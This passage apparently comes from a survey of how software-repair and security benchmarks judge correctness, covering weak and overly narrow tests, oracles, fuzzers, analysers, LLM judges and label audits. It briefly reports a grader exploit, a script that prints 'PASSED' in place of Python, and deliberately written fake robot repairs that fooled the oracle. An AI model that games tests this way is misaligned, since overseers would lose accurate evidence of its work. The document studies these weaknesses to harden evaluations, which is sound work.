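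Across both subsets, Yu, Zhu and colleagues counted 345 wrong patches that had passed. Some passed because of a fault in the program that reads the test logs. In one Django task, the log gives a test's name on one line and its description on the next, and the program recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name. Similar errors affected the recorded test lists of 271 of Verified's 500 tasks.

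Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for weak tests more systematically:

1. GPT-5 writes extra tests from the issue, the reference fix and the original tests, then loosens any that depend on how the reference fix happens to work.
2. An analysis of the code finds the lines that affect the repaired lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes tests for those lines that no test has run.
3. GPT-5 writes subtly wrong variants of the reference fix. If a variant passes all the tests, the model writes another test that rejects it.

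The 30 best submissions on the Verified leaderboard contained 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), while UTBoost's tests rejected only 105. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Tests that a model adds can also be wrong. The team read the added tests for all 500 tasks and found that tests for 53 of them required patches to match details of the reference fix. The figures above use the corrected tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the corrections.

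Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django issue asks for a different way of passing a password to the PostgreSQL database client. The reference fix first converts the password to text, and the added tests reject 25 patches that don't. Those patches fail if someone has configured the password as a number, but the team's summary of the issue doesn't mention numbers. Whether the test is fair depends on how much an AI system should infer from an issue.

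### Narrow tests that demand unstated details

As in vulnerability repair, a developer's test can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gave this as a reason to review SWE-bench, where the best agents then solved 20% of tasks, since impossible tasks make AI systems look worse than they are. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, three per task, and kept 500. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026), a benchmark of robot software, reports that these reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests. The reviewers didn't measure how often the tests accept wrong patches, which is partly why weak tests remained in Verified.

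Many narrow tests remained too. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests require a particular implementation. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails at once.
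- In 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the task description leaves out. One fix to SymPy, a mathematics library, resolved three issues. The task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of Verified is flawed. Models can still pass some of these tasks by remembering the original fix, and such a pass can be evidence of memory more than of programming ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an unstated parameter, `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1.

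*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) extended the search to every task. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judged whether some reasonable correct fix would fail the tests. A task counted as too narrow only if both models flagged it. Among tasks classified by earlier evidence, both models flagged 89% of the narrow ones and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 117 of Verified's 500 tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%), a newer and harder benchmark.

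One flagged Django task concerns a date field that crashes when someone enters an extremely large year. The only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash, but the test passes only if the function returns the text `0-0-0`. A patch that returns the submitted values, as Django does for other invalid dates, would fail.

To check the flags by running code, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests' unstated requirements. The loosened tests still had to fail on the old code and pass with both the reference fix and the patches that had passed before. The researchers then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed.

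Loosening any test can let more patches pass, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged. In those tasks, 29% of the patches that had previously failed now passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks, the patches that the researchers inspected handled the reported case but missed a related one. The higher rate on flagged tasks, 61%, is good evidence that many of their tests are too narrow. It doesn't prove that all of the patches behind that figure are correct, especially since the model that loosened the tests was also one of the judges.

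The two kinds of error partly cancel out in a total score. The tests from SWE-ABS lowered the scores of the top 30 submissions by an average of 14.6 percentage points, or about 73 tasks each. In Aggarwal and Hu's data, loosening the narrow tests would let each of the top 30 submissions pass more tasks, with a maximum gain that ranges from 33 to 60 tasks by submission and has a median of 45. If the two groups of submissions are similar, correcting both errors would lower a typical score by only about six points. But up to about 118 of the 500 verdicts would change, so the total can look reasonable even when nearly a quarter of the verdicts are wrong.

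### An audit and two revisions of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for Verified. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter selected 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then examined these tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each selected task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so these counts could miss some broken tasks.

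The engineers and the agents differed most on weak tests. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

Two teams have since repaired the benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, from September 2026, started from 119 tasks with publicly reported problems. According to Aggarwal and Hu, its builders revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. They also blocked websites where an agent could find the original fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that with that access removed, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes.

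For V2, which appeared in October 2026, Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks. They repaired 391 and removed 89, which left 642.

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests are insufficient | 1 | 33 |
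| The grading program or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks is much higher than OpenAI's estimate, mainly because it includes 247 faults in the grading program or environment. The repairs for many of these faults only limited the run to the relevant tests.

The team's rule was to correct instructions and leave tests unchanged. For example, in a task about listing applications on a Mac, the test checks for the name `Sample`, but agents kept the full filename, `Sample.app`. The team revised the instructions to require removing `.app`. If a test depended on how the reference fix was written, the team removed the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution.

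After an engineer repaired a flagged task's instructions, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a strong check against narrow tests because it shows that a person can pass without knowing the original fix. The check doesn't show whether a wrong solution would also pass.

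This gap affects how to read the scores on V2. Claude Opus 5 passes the tests on 99.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 96.9%. But Dan and colleagues found insufficient tests to be the main defect in only 34 tasks and added a single new check. When Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, even more than on Verified. They used patches from weaker agents, so the drop for current models could be smaller. Still, Opus 5 probably solves fewer than 99.4% of the V2 tasks correctly.

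### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Project maintainers consider more than whether a patch passes the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already adopted, and accepted 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

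Some of these patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of the passing labels are wrong. The agents also couldn't respond to feedback, as a human developer would, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR also provides some evidence that narrow tests are rare. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, so the apparent conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's result may not be real. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard, so they were less likely to count a failed patch as valid.

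A maintainer's acceptance isn't a perfect label either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 accepted AI changes. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for these changes as for human changes in the same projects.

### Unstable tests and measuring an oracle in both directions

A test can give different results on the same code, for example because it depends on timing, memory or the operating system. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results for only the 484 of 500 tasks that the organisation could validate on its own machines. In SWE-Bench Pro, one testing tool started up to 128 processes for a small test file and crashed with the message "no tests ran". Dan and colleagues limited it to four processes.

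Rare random failures matter because a patch has to pass every test. If a task has 500 tests and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch passes all of them only 61% of the time (0.999^500). Builders can reduce this by running the reference fix many times and removing any test that fails.

An agent can also cause a wrong result by changing the grading environment. An early version of SWE-Bench Pro ran the tests in the same container the agent had used. A program that replaced Python with a script printing "PASSED" received full marks without editing any source code. Dan and colleagues now copy only the patch into a fresh container and run the tests there.

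Robot software is harder to test because the same program drives a robot slightly differently each time. RoboBugBench contains 33 bugs in a navigation system. Its oracle compiles each patch, runs the robot three times in a simulator, and checks measurements such as the robot's distance from the goal. A patch passes only if all three runs succeed. If a correct patch succeeds in 90% of runs, it passes 0.9^3 = 73% of the time. Requiring two successes out of three would raise this to 97%, but a wrong patch that succeeds in 30% of runs would then pass 22% of the time instead of 3%.

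Tuzikov compared the oracle's verdicts with independent labels and found that it rejected one of six correct patches and accepted two of eight wrong ones. Because these samples are very small, Tuzikov also wrote 11 fake repairs that hide a failure without fixing it. The oracle accepted all 11. It also accepted five new correct patches, which would have looked reassuring without the results on the fake repairs.

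In one bug, changing a setting to zero makes the program divide by zero. The fake repair accepts the new value, reports success, and stores it in a variable that the program never uses. This prevents the crash, but changing the setting no longer has any effect. The robot moves the same way as it would with a real repair, and the oracle has no record of which value the program uses.

A better statistical comparison of the same runs rejected four of the 11 fakes and none of the five correct patches. A stricter threshold rejected seven fakes but also one correct patch. To catch the remaining four fakes, the benchmark would have to record more of the program's internal state, because the current measurements don't distinguish them from correct patches.

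Scores also differed by type of oracle. Three Claude models repaired 67% of the bugs when the main requirement was that the program keep running, but 22% when the robot had to behave correctly. The bugs in the two groups differ, so the oracle may not be the only cause. The result fits the pattern in vulnerability repair, where many patches stop a crash without restoring correct behaviour.

Some oracles have passed only the easier check of telling a known faulty version from its known fix. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) uses an AI agent to test 200 web applications in a browser. Over three rounds, the agent's test for the bug passed on 0.2% of the faulty versions and 99.8% of the fixed ones. The agent can reliably distinguish these two versions, but in an evaluation it also has to judge patches that resemble neither.

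### Scoring the security of generated code

When an AI system writes new code, a benchmark has to judge both whether the code works and whether an attacker could exploit it. The easiest way to judge security is to run a static analyser and count the warnings. The alternative is to run the program, test its functions, and then attack it.

Suppose a model has to write a web service that shows customers their invoices. The table compares four possible programs.

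| Program | Static analyser | Functional tests | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks who owns the invoice and uses a safe database query | No warning | Pass | Fails |
| Uses a safe query but doesn't check the owner | Probably no warning | Pass | Succeeds: one customer can read another's invoice |
| Checks the owner and builds the query from text, but first converts the invoice number to an integer | Probably a warning about SQL injection | Pass | Fails |
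| Returns an error to every request | No warning | Fail | Fails |

The analyser looks for suspicious patterns in the code, so it can miss the second program's flaw and raise a false alarm about the third. The attack classifies both correctly. But neither method shows that the fourth program is useless, so a benchmark also needs functional tests.

A program should count as a success only if it passes all the functional tests and resists all the attacks. Reporting the two results separately can hide how many programs do both. If 60 of 100 programs pass the tests and 70 resist the attacks, anywhere from 30 to 60 could do both.

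Several benchmarks score programs this way. BaxBench runs attacks against the server-side code that models write for web applications. CWEval uses smaller programming tasks with functional and security tests. SecRepoBench and SecureAgentBench place each task inside an existing project. According to Shi and colleagues, SecRepoBench has 318 tasks from 27 projects, SecureAgentBench has 105 from 41, and both use the projects' own tests to check that the code works.

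The need for functional tests limits the size of such benchmarks. When Shi and colleagues built CyberGym-E2E, they had about 1,200 vulnerabilities with a working PoC and a confirmed fix. AI agents could set up usable tests for only about 800, and 615 remained after expert review. The researchers lost roughly half of the candidates because nobody could show that a patched program still worked.

Static analysers need no tests, so they are practical for studying large numbers of real changes. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) used the analysers Pylint, for code quality, and Bandit, for security, on AI agents' proposals to reorganise existing code. Developers accepted 73.5% of the proposals, including some with new Bandit warnings that nobody had visibly discussed. The warnings alone don't show whether the developers overlooked real flaws or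 recognised false alarms.

A successful attack is strong evidence that code is insecure, provided the same attack fails on a secure version. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of security, because the program may have a different flaw or the attack may not have reached the relevant code. For example, an attack that requests `/invoice/17` will fail if the generated program uses the address `/bills/17`, even if anyone can read the bills. Correct code can fail an ordinary repair test that depends on unstated details, whereas insecure code can pass a security test with the same fault. Builders can avoid this by specifying the addresses and data formats in the task and counting an attack's result only if a normal request to the same address works.

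## Labelling safe code and bugs that do not crash

Neither a failed attack nor a clean sanitizer run proves that a program is secure. One input that triggers a bug is enough to label code vulnerable, but the label "safe" is a claim about every input. A run tests only one input, along one path through the code, for the errors that the sanitizer checks. In pjsip, for example, a STUN message with a correct length passes through the faulty length check without causing an error.

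Detection benchmarks still need some code labelled safe, because otherwise a system could get a perfect score by calling everything vulnerable. Most treat code as safe if nobody has reported a bug in it, but in the Firefox releases that Croft and colleagues studied, such labels missed most of the vulnerabilities. Some types of bug stayed hidden much longer than others, with use-after-free bugs averaging 246 days, buffer overflows 209 and input-validation errors only 26. Adding the hidden vulnerabilities to the training labels also improved the team's baseline model, which went from ranking a vulnerable file above a supposedly clean one 70% of the time to 89%.

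### What can replace the label "safe"

Builders can't establish that code is safe, but they can establish narrower claims and use those as labels.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The PoC fails on the repaired version | This input no longer triggers the target bug | Other inputs and every other bug |
| Long fuzzing without a failure | This fuzz target, build and running time produced no report | Code that never ran, and conditions that no input met |
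| No warning from a static analyser | None of its rules matched the code it managed to read | Bugs without a rule, and files it skipped |
| Successful bounded verification | No listed error occurs within the bound | Longer runs and unlisted errors |

The repaired version is the most useful of these, as long as the label names the bug that was fixed. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written patches with the developers' own and found an access-control hole in Apache InLong, a data-integration tool, that had gone undiscovered for more than three years. An AI-written patch for a different, already known vulnerability, CVE-2023-31066, happened to close it. The label "safe" would have been wrong for the officially repaired version all that time, but "repaired for CVE-2023-31066" would have been defensible.

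Labelling code "safe" because its known bug has been fixed can inflate the count of false alarms. For each of SecPRBench's 265 code changes, Yang and colleagues made a companion task with the later fix added. The eight AI models they tested still reported at least one problem in 60% to 97% of the companion tasks. If these tasks were labelled "safe", all those reports would count as false alarms, although some may describe real bugs that nobody has recorded. The team therefore measures how many target bugs a model finds and gives no false-alarm rate.

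### How much silence from a fuzzer or an analyser proves

*A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) tested 13 fuzzers and five static analysers on a version of Magma with 112 planted bugs. Each fuzzer got ten 48-hour runs per program. Because the bugs were known, the results show how often a tool reports nothing even though a bug is present.

| Tool | Bugs found | Bugs missed |
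|---|---|---|
| AFL++, the best fuzzer | 37 | 75 (67%) |
| All 13 fuzzers together | 43 | 69 (62%) |
| CodeQL, the best analyser, by automatic matching | 31 | 81 (72%) |
| CodeQL, after a check by hand | 8 | 104 (93%) |
| All five analysers, after a check by hand | 12 | 100 (89%) |

CodeQL has two figures because the automatic count matched warnings to bugs loosely. It counted any warning of a similar type in the right function as a detection, and it accepted up to 27 related types for each bug. Two researchers read all 424 warnings in the affected functions and found that only 35 described the planted bug well enough for a reviewer to identify it. By the automatic count, 39 bugs went undetected by every tool. The corrected number is between 57 and 69, at least half of the total.

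Suppose there is a 50% chance that a program contains a certain bug, and AFL++ finds such bugs 33% of the time, as it did in Magma. If AFL++ reports nothing, the chance falls only to 40%:

```
0.5 × (1 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.33) = 0.40
```

With CodeQL's corrected rate of 7%, it falls to 48%. Magma's canaries make the fuzzers' results look somewhat better than they would with a real sanitizer, which would miss some of the errors, but any planted bugs that no longer work make those results look worse.

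Coverage helps to interpret a fuzzing run that finds no bug. In libxml2, OpenSSL and PHP, many of the missed bugs were in code that the fuzzers never ran, so finding nothing there is no evidence that the code is safe. In Poppler, SQLite and libpng, the fuzzers often ran the faulty code without meeting the conditions that trigger the bug. Fuzzing on the team's 64-bit machines could not have found one PHP bug, because it depends on a number that overflows only on 32-bit machines. A label based on fuzzing should therefore record the fuzz target, the build, the platform, the running time, and whether the fuzzer ran the code in question.

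A static analyser may also report nothing because it never analysed the code. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three analysers on 20,000 C and C++ cases, half vulnerable and half repaired. Every run of one analyser, Semgrep, ended with the status "success", but its logs contained parser errors or timeouts in 79% of the cases. Another, Infer, gave apparently clean results for thousands of builds that had failed or were empty.

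The number of warnings hardly distinguished vulnerable from repaired code. When one vulnerable and one repaired case were compared at random, the vulnerable one had more warnings between 49.5% and 52.6% of the time, depending on the analyser and its version, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 50%. In the web proxy HAProxy, for example, CodeQL printed the same overflow warning before and after a repair, because the repair didn't change the line it flagged.

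### Bounded verification

Formal verification can cover all inputs at once, within limits. A bounded model checker translates the program and the error into one logical formula:

```
start(s1) ∧ step(s1, s2) ∧ … ∧ step(s(k−1), sk) ∧ (error(s1) ∨ … ∨ error(sk))
```

Each *s* is a program state, meaning the position in the code and the values of the variables. The formula is true if the program can start in *s1*, move through legal steps, and reach an error in one of the first *k* states. A solver searches for values that make it true. Any values it finds describe a concrete run that fails, which is good evidence for the label "vulnerable". If it proves that none exist, no run reaches the error within the first *k* states.

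*Finding Software Vulnerabilities in Open-Source C Projects via Bounded Model Checking* (2023) explains how one such tool, ESBMC, handles loops: it copies out the body of the loop up to the bound. This can hide a bug. In the following line, `buf` has ten elements and the user chooses `n`:

```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) buf[i] = 0;
```

The eleventh pass writes past the end. A check that covers eleven passes finds the error, but one that covers only eight finds none for any `n`.

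Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024), in *How secure is AI-generated Code*, used ESBMC to label 331,000 C programs written by language models. They separate "verification successful" from "unknown", which means the tool ran out of time. A dataset with only two labels can easily lose this distinction. A "successful" result covers only the 33 kinds of error on the tool's list, which includes bad pointers and arithmetic overflows but not SQL injection or weak cryptography. *The FormAI Dataset* (2023), which describes the first version of this collection, notes that a slower processor can turn a result into a timeout, so the labels also depend on the hardware.

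The programs have 86 lines on average. Verifying a whole browser or media library this way would be far harder, so most benchmarks could realistically use the method only for small, separate pieces of code.

### Writing a check for a bug that does not crash

For bugs that break a rule without crashing, builders have to state the rule and write a program that tests it. Liu and colleagues do this for access control. Every web application has an intended policy on which requests to allow, and an access-control vulnerability is a request that the policy denies but the code allows. The opposite mistake, denying a request that the policy allows, makes the application less useful, and careless repairs often introduce it.

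Suppose a note-taking service lets any user read any note by changing the number in the address. The following check is in the style of the team's benchmark, BAC-Bench, which has 46 such vulnerabilities from six applications:

1. Create two users, Alice and Bob. As Alice, save a private note containing a long random marker.
2. As Bob, request Alice's note. The code is vulnerable if the response contains the marker.
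3. As Alice, request the same note. The response must contain the marker.
4. Delete the note and both users.

```
leak  = marker in read(note, user=Bob)
works = marker in read(note, user=Alice)
pass  = works and not leak
```

The marker makes the verdict exact because nobody can guess it, so Bob can have it only if the service returned it to him. Comparing how similar Bob's and Alice's pages look would require an arbitrary threshold. Step 3 rejects a patch that locks everyone out, and step 4 keeps one check from affecting the next.

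Forbidden changes need a different test, because the service may return "OK" or an error whether or not it saved anything. In this test, Bob tries to write his own marker into Alice's note. The test then checks for the marker in the database and opens the note as Alice to see if it appears there.

The same approach works for other kinds of bug, with different observations.

| Bug | Rule | Possible check | Remaining gap |
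|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | The database treats input as data, never as a command | Plant a marked record that the query should not return, then try to retrieve it through the input field | Another field may be open |
| Logic error | A transfer between accounts leaves the total unchanged | Compare the total before and after, including for negative and very large amounts | Rules that nobody wrote down |
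| Cryptographic error | The program rejects altered messages | Change one byte of a signed message and require a rejection | An attacker may be able to guess the key |
| Race | A single-use voucher works once | Redeem it from two sessions at the same moment, many times | The harmful timing may never occur |

A person still has to decide what the rule is, because the intended policy of a web application is rarely written down. A request that would be an attack in one application can be normal use in another. For example, if Bob is Alice's manager, the service may be right to show him the note. An executable check can apply a policy consistently, but it can't show that the builders understood the policy correctly.

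*LogicHunter* (2026) uses a language model to classify whether strange behaviour in a software library is a bug, which avoids the need to write a rule for each case. The classifications can differ between runs even with the model's temperature set to zero, so they are less suitable as permanent labels.

### How reliable such checks are

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) determines whether code is vulnerable only by running attack scripts. The benchmark gives a coding agent three ordinary-looking tasks in turn, which together create a vulnerability in a web application. It then starts the finished application in a fresh container and runs the script against it. To rule out scripts that always report success, the benchmark requires each script to fail on the reference code after the first and second tasks and succeed after the third.

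Reliable scripts were hard to get. The team kept 199 of about 400 candidates, and roughly 45% of the rejections were for attacks that worked only some of the time.

To look for false positives, the team repeated the attacks behind 100 "vulnerable" verdicts and checked the effects by hand. All 100 verdicts were right, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. But the sample covered only five of the 31 kinds of weakness, with 20 verdicts from each. Those five account for 80 of the 199 task sequences, so the result provides little evidence about the scripts for other weaknesses, such as SQL injection or races.

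The nine agents in the main experiment received 583 "secure" verdicts, and nobody checked these in the same way. Steinberg and Gal argue that the scripts can't systematically miss the attack, because each works on the reference code. But an agent's code may differ just enough from the reference for the attack to miss an open flaw, as with the invoice service. The benchmark's rates of vulnerable code are therefore closer to lower bounds than to estimates.

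### Cases that people had to settle

Some cases need a person to label them even when a PoC exists. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 48 SecPRBench cases that replay could not settle by reading the security record, the source code, the fix and any evidence they had from runs. Some of these cases involved races or failed assertions whose meaning was unclear, and others needed old builds or platforms that the team could not fully recreate.

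Seven were failed repairs. In SQLite, a developer tried to fix an over-read in the code for ZIP archives by checking that enough bytes remained. The check required 30 bytes, the length of one kind of header, but the code needed 46. The PoC works both before and after this change, so replay suggests that the change did not introduce the bug. The team kept the case because a reviewer should still have objected to the change, and recorded the automatic result next to its own decision.

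People also make labelling errors, and researchers usually estimate how many by having two people label the same items independently. The two raters in the Firefox study had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In Hassler and colleagues' study, the two researchers disagreed on 8% of their labels for the analysers' warnings. Each spent about 20 hours labelling, and they needed another four hours to resolve the differences.

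### Language models as judges

The AI systems in SecPRBench answer in free text, and a program can't check an explanation by running it. Comparing only the locations that the systems report would give credit for wrong explanations. In 68% of the misses, the system reported a problem in a file that contains the flaw but described a different mechanism. For example, one change to curl, a tool for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program later frees. All eight models reported a problem in that file, but four called it a memory leak and the three GPT models called it a logic bug.

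Yang and colleagues therefore use a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, as a judge. It first lists three to six conditions that separate the target bug from similar ones, such as the trigger and the missing check. It then looks for a finding that meets them and confirms that the flaw is present in the code under review.

A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 verdicts themselves, with some help from a language model. They reached the same verdict in all 25 cases where the judges agreed. Where the judges disagreed, the researchers sided with Opus in 21 cases and with Sonnet in four. In those four, Opus had been too lenient, for instance by supplying a step that the explanation had left out.

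These figures don't establish the judge's accuracy. Two models from the same company may sometimes agree because they make the same mistakes, and 25 correct verdicts out of 25 are compatible with an error rate of about 11%. Opus was also one of the models under test, but there is little sign of bias towards its own results. Replacing Sonnet with Opus as judge changed seven of Opus's results, four upwards and three downwards.

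The judge gave no credit on any repaired companion because its rules allow credit only when the flaw is still in the code. The result would be the same if a system wrongly reported the repaired bug every time, so it doesn't measure false alarms. To measure them, the judge would have to determine separately whether the system reported the old bug as still present.

### Which bugs end up with labels from execution

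Because crashes are much easier to check than broken rules, datasets with execution-based labels contain mostly memory errors in C and C++, and mostly those that a fuzzer can reach. Hassler and colleagues' 13 fuzzers found 43 of the 112 bugs in Magma, so a benchmark built from their results would miss the other 69. It would also contain no web applications. Yet missing authorization, which no sanitizer detects, rose from ninth to fourth place in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, as Liu and colleagues note.

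The mix of bugs in a benchmark can change its scores. SecPRBench includes 125 memory-safety bugs and 86 logic errors. On average, the eight models found 73.1% of the memory-safety bugs but only 51.5% of the logic errors. Their average over the whole benchmark was 63.3%, so including only memory-safety bugs would have raised it by about ten points. Part of the gap between the two classes arises because about a third of the logic errors are in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, where the models did worst. Outside V8, every model still found a smaller share of the logic errors than of the memory-safety bugs, by 4 to 22 points. Separate scores for each class of bug show such differences, but only if every class has enough cases, and SecPRBench has just ten concurrency bugs.

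## Measuring label error and weighing it against cost

Every labelling method produces some wrong labels. Builders can estimate how many with an audit, in which people check a sample of the labels. The result shows how far to trust the scores and whether better labels would be worth paying for.

### Auditing a labelled set

An audit needs a written rule for what counts as a correct label, because different rules can give very different error rates for the same dataset. Sijwali and colleagues recorded their rules in a dated log before they recruited raters, which makes it harder to adjust the rules to fit the raters' answers.

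The next step is to divide the items into groups that probably have different error rates, called strata, and sample each group separately. Ding and Wu did this when they rechecked their audit of CyberGym.

| Label from the first audit | Tasks | Rechecked | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| Fixed version still has a bug that fits the description | 149 | 25 | 2 |
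| Description and fix both concern another bug | 98 | 18 | 0 |
| Only the description is misleading | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the fix is wrong | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A simple random sample of 90 tasks would have contained about 73 from the first row and perhaps one from the last two rows together. Oversampling the small groups gives some information about each, but the overall error rate then has to be weighted by group size. The raw rate is 2 in 90, or 2.2%. The weighted rate is (149 / 1,400) × (2 / 25) = 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels in 1,400.

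Weighting matters more when a dataset combines good and bad evidence. RootSink's raters accepted most of the root causes found by testing parts of the fix but few of those taken from sanitizer reports. The audited version had 708 root causes from such tests, 691 from sanitizer reports and 59 suggestions from code patterns. Neither rater accepted any of the 13 suggestions in the sample. When the acceptance rates are weighted by these shares, 37% of the root causes were right according to the first rater and 51% according to the second. The first rater's rate for the tested root causes was 68%, which would be misleading as a figure for the whole dataset.

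A group of labels can contain errors even when checks find none. If a share *q* of the labels is wrong, the probability that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. This gives the limit of 7.5% for Ding and Wu's 40 clean checks. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean checks. When checks do find errors, the margin of error also depends on the sample size. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi chose 70 functions per dataset for a margin of ten percentage points at 90% confidence.

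Two people should rate each item independently, without seeing the recorded label or each other's answers. Cohen's kappa then compares the observed share of agreement, *a*, with the share expected by chance, *c*:

```
kappa = (a − c) / (1 − c)
```

The correction for chance is necessary because labels are often lopsided. If two raters each marked a random 95% of the labels correct, they would still agree on about 90% of items. The raters in Croft and colleagues' audit reached a kappa of 0.63. In the RootSink audit, the raters agreed on the type of root cause in 83% of 150 items, with a kappa of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.86). Sijwali and colleagues also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.82, a measure that is less sensitive to lopsided labels. High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, since the same material may have misled both.

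An audit should record "unclear" as a separate answer. Suppose reviewers call 70 of 100 labels right, 15 wrong and 15 unclear. The share of correct labels is between 70% and 85%, and the audit should report both figures. Croft and colleagues counted ambiguous labels as correct, which gives the upper figure, while Sijwali and colleagues never counted "unclear" as confirming a label. Unclear answers also affect agreement rates. The RootSink raters gave the same answer about the location of the root cause in 75% of items, but that includes 17 items that both called unclear.

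Finally, the sample has to include both accepted and rejected items. An audit of functions labelled vulnerable can't show how many vulnerable functions were labelled safe, and an audit of passing patches can't show how many correct patches failed.

Checking only suspicious items finds errors faster, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, flagged questions in cybersecurity benchmarks when most models disagreed with the recorded answer. An automatic verifier with web search checked 998 of these questions and confirmed an error in 238, or 23.8%. That is the share of checked flags that were correct. The share of wrong answers across the benchmarks could be much lower, though it also includes errors that were never flagged because the models made the same mistakes.

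### What wrong labels do to a detector's score

Suppose a dataset labels 1,000 functions vulnerable but only 250 of them are, the same share that one audit found in BigVul. A perfect detector flags only those 250. The benchmark counts the other 750 as misses, so the detector's measured recall, the share of functions labeled vulnerable that it flags, is 25%.

| Detector | Flags among the 1,000 | Measured recall | Flags that are right |
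|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 250 | 25% | 100% |
| Flags every function that a security fix changed | 1,000 | 100% | 25% |

On this dataset, a detector can exceed 25% recall only by flagging functions that aren't vulnerable. If the "safe" labels are all correct, a perfect detector's F1 score is 40%. In practice, some functions labeled "safe" are vulnerable, and each one the perfect detector flags counts as a false alarm. If it flags 250 of them, its measured precision falls to 50% and its F1 to 33%.

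Croft and colleagues measured this effect by testing LineVul, a vulnerability detector, on the functions they had checked by hand, first with the original labels and then with corrected ones. All these functions had originally been labelled vulnerable, so every alarm had counted as right. With the corrected labels, precision fell from 100% to 71% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 20% on D2A. These figures are slightly below the share of correct labels in each sample, so LineVul's alarms were no more accurate than the labels it had learned from. Recall didn't change significantly, but the test contained no functions labelled safe, so it couldn't reveal vulnerabilities mislabelled as safe.

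### Correcting a pass rate

For tasks with a pass/fail grader, such as a PoC replay or a test suite, a simple formula connects the grader's errors to the score. Let *p* be the true share of correct answers, *s* the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The observed pass rate *r* is then:

```
r = s·p + f·(1 − p)
```

Solving for *p* gives:

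```
p = (r − f) / (s − f)
```

If a system passes 90% of tasks, and the grader accepts 98% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, the true rate is:

```
p = (0.90 − 0.60) / (0.98 − 0.60) = 0.30 / 0.38 ≈ 0.79
```

For 1,000 answers, this works out as follows.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 774 | 16 | 790 |
| Wrong | 126 | 84 | 210 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

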